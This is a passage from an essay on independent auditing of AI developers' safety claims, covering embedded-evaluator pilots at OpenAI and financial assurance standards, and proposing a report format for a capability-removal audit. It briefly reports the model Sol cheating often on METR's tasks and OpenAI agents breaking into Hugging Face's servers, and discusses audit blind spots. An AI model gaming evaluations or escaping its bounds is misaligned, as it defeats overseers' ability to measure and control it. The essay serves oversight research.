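METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report for confidential details and leave its conclusions about safety alone. METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. METR still calls the arrangement an excellent step forward and thinks it is reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental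 leaks.

OpenAI's right of approval mattered because METR's own measurements did not settle whether Sol was significantly ahead of other leading models. METR estimates how long a person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of its figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead partly from the long-term trend and partly from test scores that OpenAI had shared. As long as those scores stayed private, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion.

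METR needed no approval to publish anything that depended only on public information, but an auditor of a removal claim would usually need the developer's approval, because the corpus, filter and training logs of a closed model are all private. An informal understanding about how the developer will use that power may also be harder to keep when an unwelcome finding could delay a release, and readers see only the reports that the developer approved.

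### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed with OpenAI beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. California's SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report the incident, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly.

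OpenAI seems to have made little use of its right to redact. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, note that the investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the activity had begun weeks earlier and continued afterwards. They could not query the model that had run 95% of the agents. The three investigators also had six days to review well over a thousand long transcripts. Even if all three had read every day, each would have needed to finish more than 55 a day, so they left much of the reading to Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the activity.

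Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of events "shifted greatly" during its last visit, when it got a much more complete dataset. If the work had ended one visit earlier, the team's three members, though capable and honest, might have published a substantially different account.

Suppose the developer in the invented example limits the audit of its removal claim to the main pretraining run. The auditor might find that corpus clean and never learn that hazardous text entered in the shorter stage that followed. A fixed list of questions has a similar drawback, because an auditor often learns which questions matter only after seeing some of the evidence. The auditor could ask for the right to add questions and to follow a finding into earlier or later stages of training.

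Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders at all and accept that the limits may have had legitimate reasons. But they object that the company under investigation chose both the investigators and what they saw.

### The negotiations over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have editorial independence. At the time, both companies were planning to let evaluators work inside their offices, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation.

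In private talks, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which cites two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that findings might reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

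*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports until those firms have learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can disclose that it made large cuts.

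OpenAI's reply describes a narrower power than the right of approval in METR's June agreement. The size of the difference depends on what counts as a secret detail, because a company can leave an evaluator's conclusions unchanged and still redact much of the best evidence for them, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment.

### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily started the programme with credible partners, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

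*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can ask for more during the review, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

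If an auditor of a removal claim asked for the filter's scores and the developer refused, the right to publish that refusal would let readers of the report learn that the scores exist and that the developer withheld them. Without that right, readers could not tell whether the developer had refused to share the scores or the auditor had never asked for them.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can see it in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives, or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

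The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. This may be tolerable for a review of OpenAI's tests, since Transluce can illustrate its findings with released models. But suppose an auditor checking a removal claim worked under the same ban, with a pair of models like those Chen and colleagues trained at Anthropic. If the developer had released only the filtered model, the auditor could report that it answered 30.8% of the hazard questions correctly, but not that the unfiltered model answered 33.7%. Readers couldn't tell how much the filtering had lowered the score. The auditor could ask for an exception for comparison scores, which reveal very little about how the unreleased model works.

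### What employees tell an evaluator

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo studies whether models covertly work against their developers. One of the claims it will assess is that training did not give OpenAI's models an incentive to do so. This is closer to a removal claim than most subjects in these pilots, because it concerns how training shaped a model as well as what the model does now.

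Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's summary of its publication terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

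The rule on conversations has a sensible purpose. Engineers misremember things and repeat rumours, and a company could fairly object to finding an offhand remark in a published report. A formal attestation is also better evidence than a remark because the company is accountable for it, much as managers are accountable for their written representations to a financial auditor.

For a removal claim, though, the rule would be most restrictive where the auditor has the least other evidence. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team also trained on a folder of licensed journals that is missing from the developer's list. To publish this without the developer's attestation, the auditor would have to confirm it independently, which might require file logs or payment records that the developer can refuse to hand over. If the engineer said instead that the model could explain a dangerous procedure,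 the auditor could check this by testing the model.

The right to report a refusal is of limited help here, because a developer might decline to attest whether or not the engineer's remark was true. It might also decline because nobody could confirm the remark, or because the answer would reveal a commercial contract. Suppose the developer would decline 80% of the time if the remark was true and damaging, and 60% of the time if it was not. If the auditor initially gave the remark a 20% chance of being true and damaging, a refusal would raise that to only 25%. A refusal would be more informative if the developer had to give its reason to someone who could check it, such as a board committee, because it would then be harder to refuse for convenience.

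The developer can also control whom evaluators talk to. Apollo may speak freely with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees show outside researchers what they are missing.

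OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can request official statements on things they learn informally.

An approved list shows employees exactly which conversations the company permits. They may want to know this after OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in October, one of whom had been METR's technical contact. But an employee who knew about an undisclosed dataset would probably not want to discuss it for the first time in front of a company representative. For a removal claim, it would help if the auditor could add names to the list, and if staff also had a confidential channel to a board committee or a regulator.

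On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

METR's new agreement with OpenAI looks more flexible on scope. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Within that run, it can set its own priorities, sample checkpoints and revise its searches as it learns more. An auditor checking a removal claim would want the same freedom, but over every training stage.

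### The White House accord

Under a White House accord, developers are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and he finds this plausible. Transluce's six weeks will run past the deadline. It expects to follow them with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

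A developer can hire an auditor on time and still show the auditor very little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published nearly seven weeks before Apollo announced its own pilot, warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

### Why developers want control

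Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they show. The mix of sources in a training corpus, the order in which they are used in training and the design of a filter can all be very valuable to a competitor. An evaluator may also work with competing developers. In the autumn of 2026, METR had a team with employee-like access at Anthropic while it was agreeing to assess OpenAI.

Security is another concern, because each additional person who can reach a model's weights has an account that a thief might use. Even ordinary access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used only a model's online interface to extract training data or to train another model to copy its abilities.

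One argument for restricting publication applies to removal claims but hardly to tests of deception or monitoring: the filter's output is a guide to hazardous material. Most of the removed documents may already be on the public web, but a would-be weapon maker does not know which of several billion pages are worth reading. They could find out where to start from a list of the removed documents sorted by the classifier's hazard score, even if it contained only titles.

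Some less obvious disclosures would have the same effect. If a developer published the hash of every removed document, anyone with a copy of the same web crawl could hash its pages and look for matches. Publishing the list of documents that the filter kept could also reveal the removed ones, because a reader could subtract that list from the crawl. The remaining pages would include some that the developer had dropped as duplicates or spam, but there would still be far fewer to search. A single hash of the whole list, such as the root of a Merkle tree, does not have this problem.

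Publishing the findings may also be dangerous. If an auditor reported that the filter had missed papers on a particular technique in a particular language, a malicious reader would know what to look up and what to ask the model. The prompts that elicited the most hazardous knowledge from the model are equally sensitive.

The information a developer wants to keep secret is often the evidence an auditor needs. A person with experience of earlier dealings with the AI companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. The overlap is very large when a developer claims to have removed hazardous capabilities. For example, the filter's cut-off score is part of a commercial recipe, but it is also one of the first things an auditor would want to know.

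### How evaluators answer

These are strong arguments against publishing the documents but weaker ones against letting an auditor read them, because a developer can control who the readers are, where they read and what they take away.

A developer can insist that the auditor's staff be vetted. OpenAI may screen Transluce's people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and OpenAI's announcement also mentions cooling-off periods, which presumably limit how soon an assessor can move to a competitor. To check a removal claim, a few vetted virologists could read the removed text and publish only counts, such as how many of 1,000 randomly chosen documents were hazardous. A count would not help anyone build a weapon. But a developer could use vetting to reject an evaluator who had been critical before, so the agreement might require written reasons for a rejection or leave the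 decision to a public body.

Auditors can also read sensitive files on the developer's premises and machines, as the Hugging Face investigators did, so that the files never leave the site. But after the visit, the auditor cannot go back to a document to check a doubtful point, and a second auditor cannot tell whether the developer is showing them the same files. The first auditor could take away a single hash covering everything they read, which would let the second confirm that the files had not changed without revealing their contents.

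*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators, like model owners, have information to keep private, and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect both. With protected hardware, an auditor might run secret hazard questions on secret weights, and each side would learn only the scores.

If a developer still refuses some kind of access, it may be able to offer the auditor something else instead. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries and computing power can sometimes make up for limited access to a model's internals. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups, but access was decisive for detecting substituted answers. A developer that won't let an auditor see a model's hidden layers could therefore offer more computing power for fine-tuning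 tests. But no number of queries would show whether the document list is complete, so an auditor should not give up the file logs in exchange.

Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, whose members can compare them with the published version. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it is part of the board of OpenAI's foundation, and the public would learn of an improper redaction only if someone chose to disclose it. Transluce's terms include no mention of a copy for a regulator.

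A public body would be a better place for the full report of a removal audit, as long as it could store the hazardous parts securely. Drug companies also have trade secrets, but they must give the FDA their unpublished results. Turner's group could find the missing antidepressant trials only because the FDA had those files.

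## How a verification report should state its dependence

Most people who rely on an audit never see the evidence, and many read only the conclusion. The auditor in the invented example therefore has to word the conclusion to show how much of it depends on the developer. Financial auditors face the same problem and have several standard forms of report for different amounts of evidence.

### The forms accountants use

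International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 covers subjects other than past accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. It offers two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then gives the opinion that the company's statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and says only that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. A limited assurance report must also warn readers that this level of assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

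An auditor who barely looked could truthfully use the negative form, "nothing has come to our attention." In the invented example, that statement would be true after a clean sample of 10,000 documents, which still allows 300,000 hazardous ones on the list, and also after a clean sample of 300,000, which allows only 10,000. Readers need to know what the auditor did before they can interpret the statement.

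Under International Standard on Related Services (ISRS) 4400, the auditor and the client agree on a list of procedures, and the auditor carries them out and reports the findings. For example, the auditor might report drawing 300,000 documents at random from the developer's list and finding none that its experts considered hazardous. A report of agreed procedures gives no assurance, so readers have to decide what the findings imply. This kind of report suits thin evidence, but the client helps choose the procedures and may prefer ones it expects to pass.

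Under ISA 705, when an auditor cannot get enough evidence on a matter, the form of the opinion depends on how much damage an undetected error could do. If the possible effects are material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" that matter. If they could be both material and pervasive, the auditor disclaims an opinion. Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items, involve a large part of the accounts, or are fundamental to understanding them. An auditor who has enough evidence and finds pervasive errors gives an adverse opinion, which states that the accounts are wrong.

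### Choosing a form for the removal claim

An auditor should offer assurance only if they expect to get enough evidence for a conclusion. The assurance can be reasonable or limited, depending on how much confidence readers need. Under ISAE 3000, if the client's terms restrict the work so much that the auditor would have to disclaim a conclusion, the auditor must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. The two sides can still agree on procedures for the auditor to carry out. If the client imposes the restriction after work has begun, the auditor asks the client to lift it and looks for the same evidence elsewhere. If that fails, the auditor qualifies the conclusion, disclaims one or withdraws.

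In the invented example, documents missing from the developer's list could have taught the model anything. The possible effects are therefore pervasive, and an auditor who had already accepted the job would have to disclaim an opinion on the whole removal claim. But the developer made clear from the start that it would provide only the list, two checkpoints and a folder of results, so the auditor should not have accepted an assurance engagement covering the whole claim.

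The auditor could take on narrower work by carrying out agreed procedures on the document list and giving limited assurance on a claim about one checkpoint. That claim might be that three weeks of testing by stated methods produced no useful help with a viral weapon.

With full inspection, the auditor could also give reasonable assurance that the filter produces the stated deletions from the stated text, because it could rerun the filter. It would still have to take the developer's word that the corpus is complete. A qualified opinion would understate this problem. "The capability was removed, except that we could not establish whether the corpus was complete" sounds as if most of the claim holds either way, but the developer's whole explanation for the missing capability depends on the corpus being complete.

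ISA 705 also bars an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole from giving a clean opinion on part of them in the same report, because that would contradict the disclaimer. A removal audit could cause similar confusion if the developer's announcement quoted only the favourable part. The auditor should put a narrower conclusion in a separate report, or word it as a finding about what the auditor did.

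### The four AI Assurance Levels

Accounting standards do not specify what access an auditor needs to a language model. Brundage and colleagues do this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs): limited, moderate, high and very high. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety classifiers on or off; written representations; some interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed training runs; deliberate concealment | Most of what the company states |
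| AAL-2, at least several months | Some access to model internals; samples of logs and training data; computing records; interviews across departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
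| AAL-3, several years | Full access to all models and to training data; detailed computing accounts; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed runs, if the computing accounts are adequate | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | That the cryptography and the verification design are sound |

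In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought that with significant early investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, a million dollars or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 and AAL-4. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

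By these descriptions, a removal claim needs a very high level of assurance. An AAL-2 auditor sees only part of the training data. An AAL-3 auditor gets the training data and cryptographic evidence of how the developer used it, which could reveal that a folder of journals was missing. But the sample conclusion for AAL-3 rules out only undisclosed runs above an agreed size, and fine-tuning a copy of the model on virology papers could be far smaller. Only AAL-4 is meant to catch small hidden runs. Neither level that Brundage and colleagues expected to be available in 2026 could establish that the corpus was complete or that no hidden copy existed.

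A single level can also hide how uneven an auditor's access is. Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about it, and time. Their lowest level combines queries with minimal information, and their highest combines full access to the model's internals with comprehensive information. The auditor in the example has the weights of two checkpoints, which is close to the highest level of model access, but has almost no information about how the developer trained them. If the report described this as a middle level, readers might assume the auditor had moderate access to both the model and information about its training.

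A report can also be accurate about one model but mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for one version of this error, in which an auditor examines the best-behaved system while a riskier one is in use elsewhere. They recommend that published findings list the assumptions under which the examined system represents the whole company. For a removal claim, the list would have to include the assumption that no unfiltered copy is in use.

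### AEF-1, audit cards and claim-based evaluation

Several groups have proposed formats for reporting what an evaluator did and under what conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. AEF-1 sets minimum working conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist. The evaluator must have enough technical access to assess the characteristics in question and must disclose possible conflicts of interest. The developer must not control the evaluator, and payment must not depend on the results.

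The standard has gained some support. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, links to examples of early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes AEF-1's checklist in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. One question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, which does not cover someone who has just left the company or is discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman cites an assessment of Anthropic in which the recorded answer was "No" although one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The answer was accurate, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures about the assessment, but a reader who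 looked only at the checklist would have missed the talks. A report on a removal claim would have the same weakness if it covered only a fixed set of questions, so the auditor should also be free to add anything that could affect the conclusion.

A report should also explain why any entry is blank. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects using public documents, and had to explain that "not documented" means unreported, not absent. In a removal audit, a blank under "file logs" could mean that the developer refused to provide them, that it never kept any, or that the auditor didn't ask. The reason matters because a refusal is grounds for suspicion, while failing to ask is a weakness in the audit.

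In 2025, Staufer and colleagues proposed audit cards, which are structured summaries that accompany an evaluation and cover the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the kind of access the evaluators had.

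Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) organises an evaluation around the developer's claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. It sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the company's control. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it while in use inside the company, and that the company would detect subversive reasoning. None of these concerns removed capabilities, but the approach carries over well. If an evaluator verified the claim about tests but not the one about training, readers could see which claim remained unverified.

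The formats complement one another. In the invented example, an AEF-1 checklist would help readers judge whether the auditor was independent of the developer. An audit card would also record that the auditor had two checkpoints and no filter. A claim-based report would identify the claim left unverified because the filter was missing. Brundage and colleagues would also have the auditor give the reason for each exclusion, such as a lack of time or a refusal of access.

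### A statement of dependence for the invented example

The layout below is a proposal that combines elements of these formats, and nobody appears to have tested it. It takes the idea of separate assertions from financial auditing and claim-based evaluation, and the record of refused requests from the terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI. The last column, which is new, describes what would follow if what the developer said were false.

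Suppose the auditor recorded a hash of the document list, drew 375,000 documents at random and graded them with a model that caught 80% of the known hazardous documents added to the sample. Experts read everything else the model flagged and found nothing hazardous. The auditor also reran the developer's tests and spent three weeks on tests of its own, using different prompts, a search tool, virology papers supplied in the prompt and fine-tuning. Neither checkpoint gave any useful help with a viral weapon. The developer refused several requests and said it had kept no log of its own test runs.

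| Assertion | Who chose the evidence | What the auditor checked | What the developer refused | What rests on its word | What follows if its word is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter ran as described | Nobody, since the auditor received none | Nothing | The filter, its scores and the deleted text | The whole assertion | The developer may have suppressed the knowledge instead, and users could restore it more easily |
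| The list covers the whole corpus | Developer | Only that the list did not change during the audit | File logs and suppliers' invoices | The whole assertion | The clean sample is no evidence about the missing documents, which may have taught the model virology |
| Later training brought nothing back | Nobody, since the auditor received none | Nothing | The later datasets | The whole assertion | Only the tests of the final checkpoint stand against a restored capability |
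| The filter's error rates are as stated | Auditor, from the developer's list | 375,000 documents, with none found hazardous | The deleted documents | How much hazardous text the filter caught | The filter is worse than stated, but probably fewer than 10,000 listed documents are hazardous |
| The tested checkpoint is the released one | Developer | The hashes of both checkpoints | Permission to ask the cloud company that hosts the model | That the public service uses the tested weights | The test results describe a model that the public does not use |
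| The folder contains every relevant test | Developer | The tests in the folder, which the auditor reran | Nothing, but it says it kept no log | That it left out no bad results | The folder is almost worthless, but the auditor's own tests are unaffected |
| Elicitation was strong enough | Auditor | Three weeks of tests on both checkpoints | Nothing | Nothing | Does not apply, though a stronger method might still succeed |
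| No undisclosed copy has the capability | Developer | That two managers signed a representation | A search of its stored models | The whole assertion | A dangerous model may be in use, whatever the tests found |

The table separates distrust of the developer from doubt about the tests and shows which false statements would matter most. If the developer hid some bad results, the conclusion would change very little, because the auditor ran its own tests. But if the public service used different weights from those the auditor tested, the tests would provide almost no evidence about the model that people use.

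The auditor can use the last column to decide what to request next. Contacting the cloud company could settle whether the tests apply to the public model, and the developer could easily give permission. A complete set of the developer's old test results might take weeks to assemble and add little to what the auditor already knows. The table is useful without probabilities, but if the auditor can put rough ones on the representations, it can combine them as in the earlier calculation.

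The report should also say how long each row stays valid. The pretraining corpus of a finished model doesn't change, but the developer could switch the public service to different weights the day after the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit conclusion specify the model version, safety configuration and form of release it depends on, and that it lapse when any of these changes materially. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least quarterly. For the removal claim, the auditor could check the public model every quarter and re-examine the training data only when the developer trains the model further.

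### Rewriting an overclaiming conclusion

An auditor who had done all this work might be tempted to write:

> We independently verified that the developer removed dangerous virology from its training data. The model cannot help anyone make a viral weapon.

The auditor never saw the filter, so it cannot verify that the developer removed anything. It sampled the listed documents, which may not be all the training data. "Cannot" is too strong for three weeks of unsuccessful attempts, and "the model" suggests the public version, although the auditor tested two checkpoints that the developer supplied. A corrected conclusion would be longer:

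> We give no opinion on whether filtering removed this capability. The developer refused us access to the filter, the later training data and the logs that could show whether its document list is complete. In three weeks of testing, including fine-tuning, we got no useful help with a viral weapon from the two checkpoints identified below. The developer says one of them is the released model, but we could not confirm this. We found nothing hazardous in a random sample of the listed documents, and estimate with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10,000 of the billion on the list are hazardous. If the list is incomplete, or if another copy of the model exists, people may have access to a capability we did not find.

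The corrected version opens with the disclaimer because hurried readers are most likely to miss it. It presents the tests and the sample as findings, following the accountants' rule that an auditor who cannot approve something as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of it. It also states the limits of the tests in the same sentence as the result, as Brundage and colleagues do in their sample conclusion for an AAL-1 audit. This makes it harder for the developer to quote the result without the limits.

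### Preventing boilerplate

Caveats in professional reports tend to become standard paragraphs that nobody reads or revises. After a few years, every removal audit might include the true but useless statement that "the auditor relied on information provided by the developer".

Each entry in the table should name a particular record, request or number, as in "The developer refused access to the datasets used in the final stage of training." That sentence could appear unchanged in a report on another developer only if that developer had refused the same thing. "An audit has inherent limitations" is too general, because it could appear in a report on any company. An oversight body could compare an auditor's reports across clients and question any entry that kept recurring word for word.

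Some entries will legitimately recur in every report. For example, no auditor could currently rule out a hidden fine-tuned copy. The auditor could move such limits into a short common section and keep the table for facts specific to the audit. A personal signature may also encourage care. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which requiring lead financial auditors to sign their findings improved results.

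### Can readers tell assurance levels apart?

Research on financial reports suggests that labels alone will not be enough. In a 2011 study of the standard audit report, Gray, Turner, Coram and Mock held focus groups with chief financial officers, bankers, analysts, private investors and auditors. People who used the accounts valued the audit, but many read the report only to check whether the opinion was clean. The groups also disagreed about how much assurance the report was meant to give.

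Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009) studied reactions to assurance on companies' sustainability reports. Readers had more confidence in a report when reasonable assurance came from a leading accounting firm than when the same level came from a specialist consultant. The same preference could be a serious error for a removal claim, because a biosecurity specialist may be much better than a famous accounting firm at finding out which hazardous capabilities a model still has.

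Neither study involved AI, and the AI Assurance Levels are too new for either to show how people will interpret them. A reader who doesn't know the scale might, for example, see that AAL-2 is called "moderate assurance" and not realize that the auditor had assumed the company was not actively deceiving it.

The position of a warning also matters. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned in a footnote against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. Anyone who read only the opening note and the summary would have missed the warning.

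Researchers could test the proposed statement on readers fairly cheaply before anyone adopts it. They could give one group the overclaiming conclusion, another the corrected one, and a third the corrected one with the table. They could then ask each group how likely the model is to be dangerous, and ask again after revealing that the document list was incomplete. If the statement works, the groups that saw the corrected conclusion should start out less confident that the model is safe and change their estimates less after the revelation.

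Some institutions could also use the table, even if the general public doesn't read it. An insurer might refuse to cover a model if nobody had confirmed that the tested weights were the released ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits at a stated assurance level before buying AI for high-stakes uses. For a removal claim, a government could instead specify which rows may rest on the developer's word.

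### Fairness to developers that cooperate

A developer that allows an audit may end up with a published table of refusals and doubts, while a competitor that allows none publishes a confident announcement. If customers and journalists compare the two documents, the more open company may look worse, and other companies will learn not to invite auditors.

This is probably the most serious practical problem with candid reports. One response is to apply the same table to unaudited claims. A watchdog could fill it in from public information, and for a closed model nearly every row would read "developer's word". Each kind of access a cooperative developer grants would then visibly improve its position. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent watchdogs that assess companies' public claims, and these watchdogs could fill in the table as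 part of that work.

The report should also distinguish evidence the developer refused to provide from evidence no developer could yet provide. Proof that no hidden copy exists belongs to the second group, so it would be unfair to present its absence as one company's failure. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting companies correct factual errors and add context, documenting their responses, and including those responses in the final record where appropriate. In the example, the developer could explain that it withheld the deleted text because the text was dangerous. Readers might accept that explanation for the text but not for the suppliers' invoices.

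Auditors have some choice in how harshly they judge a refusal to share evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should make adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cite ISA 705 as a precedent. Under ISA 705, however, auditors respond to missing evidence with a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, not with a finding that the accounts are wrong. This milder response seems better for a removal audit, at least at first, because developers have good reasons to protect some of the evidence. An auditor can still report that the developer gave no convincing reason for refusing, and let readers draw their own conclusions.

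Auditors need protection too, since a developer that dislikes a candid table can hire a different auditor next time. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues when the findings are unflattering.

### Does the statement show a cheat where to hide?

A published list of what the auditor did not check might help a dishonest developer choose where to put its hazardous data. The developer under audit would learn little, because it already knows which requests it refused. Its competitors and anyone preparing for a future audit could learn more. If every report showed that auditors sampled the main corpus but never the later datasets, a developer would know that virology papers were least likely to be detected in the later datasets.

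Keeping the gap secret would not close it and would leave the public too confident. A better remedy is to make the next audit less predictable. The auditor can report that it examined a random selection of training stages without revealing how it will choose them next time. It can also keep its hazard questions and the timing of unannounced requests secret. The public needs to know that the auditor tested the model's knowledge of virology, but not the wording of the questions.

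Some details are too sensitive for a public report even after the audit. Apollo Research argues that an independent party can review private evidence and report only the conclusion, which makes a developer's claim more credible without exposing its secrets. But if a report on a removal claim gave only the conclusion, readers couldn't tell how much of it rested on the auditor's work and how much on the developer's word. The auditor could give the full table to a regulator and publish a shorter version that omits the methods and any hazardous topics the filter missed. The shorter version should still include the columns for what the developer refused and what rests on its word, since knowing that the auditor never saw the file logs doesn't help anyone make a weapon.
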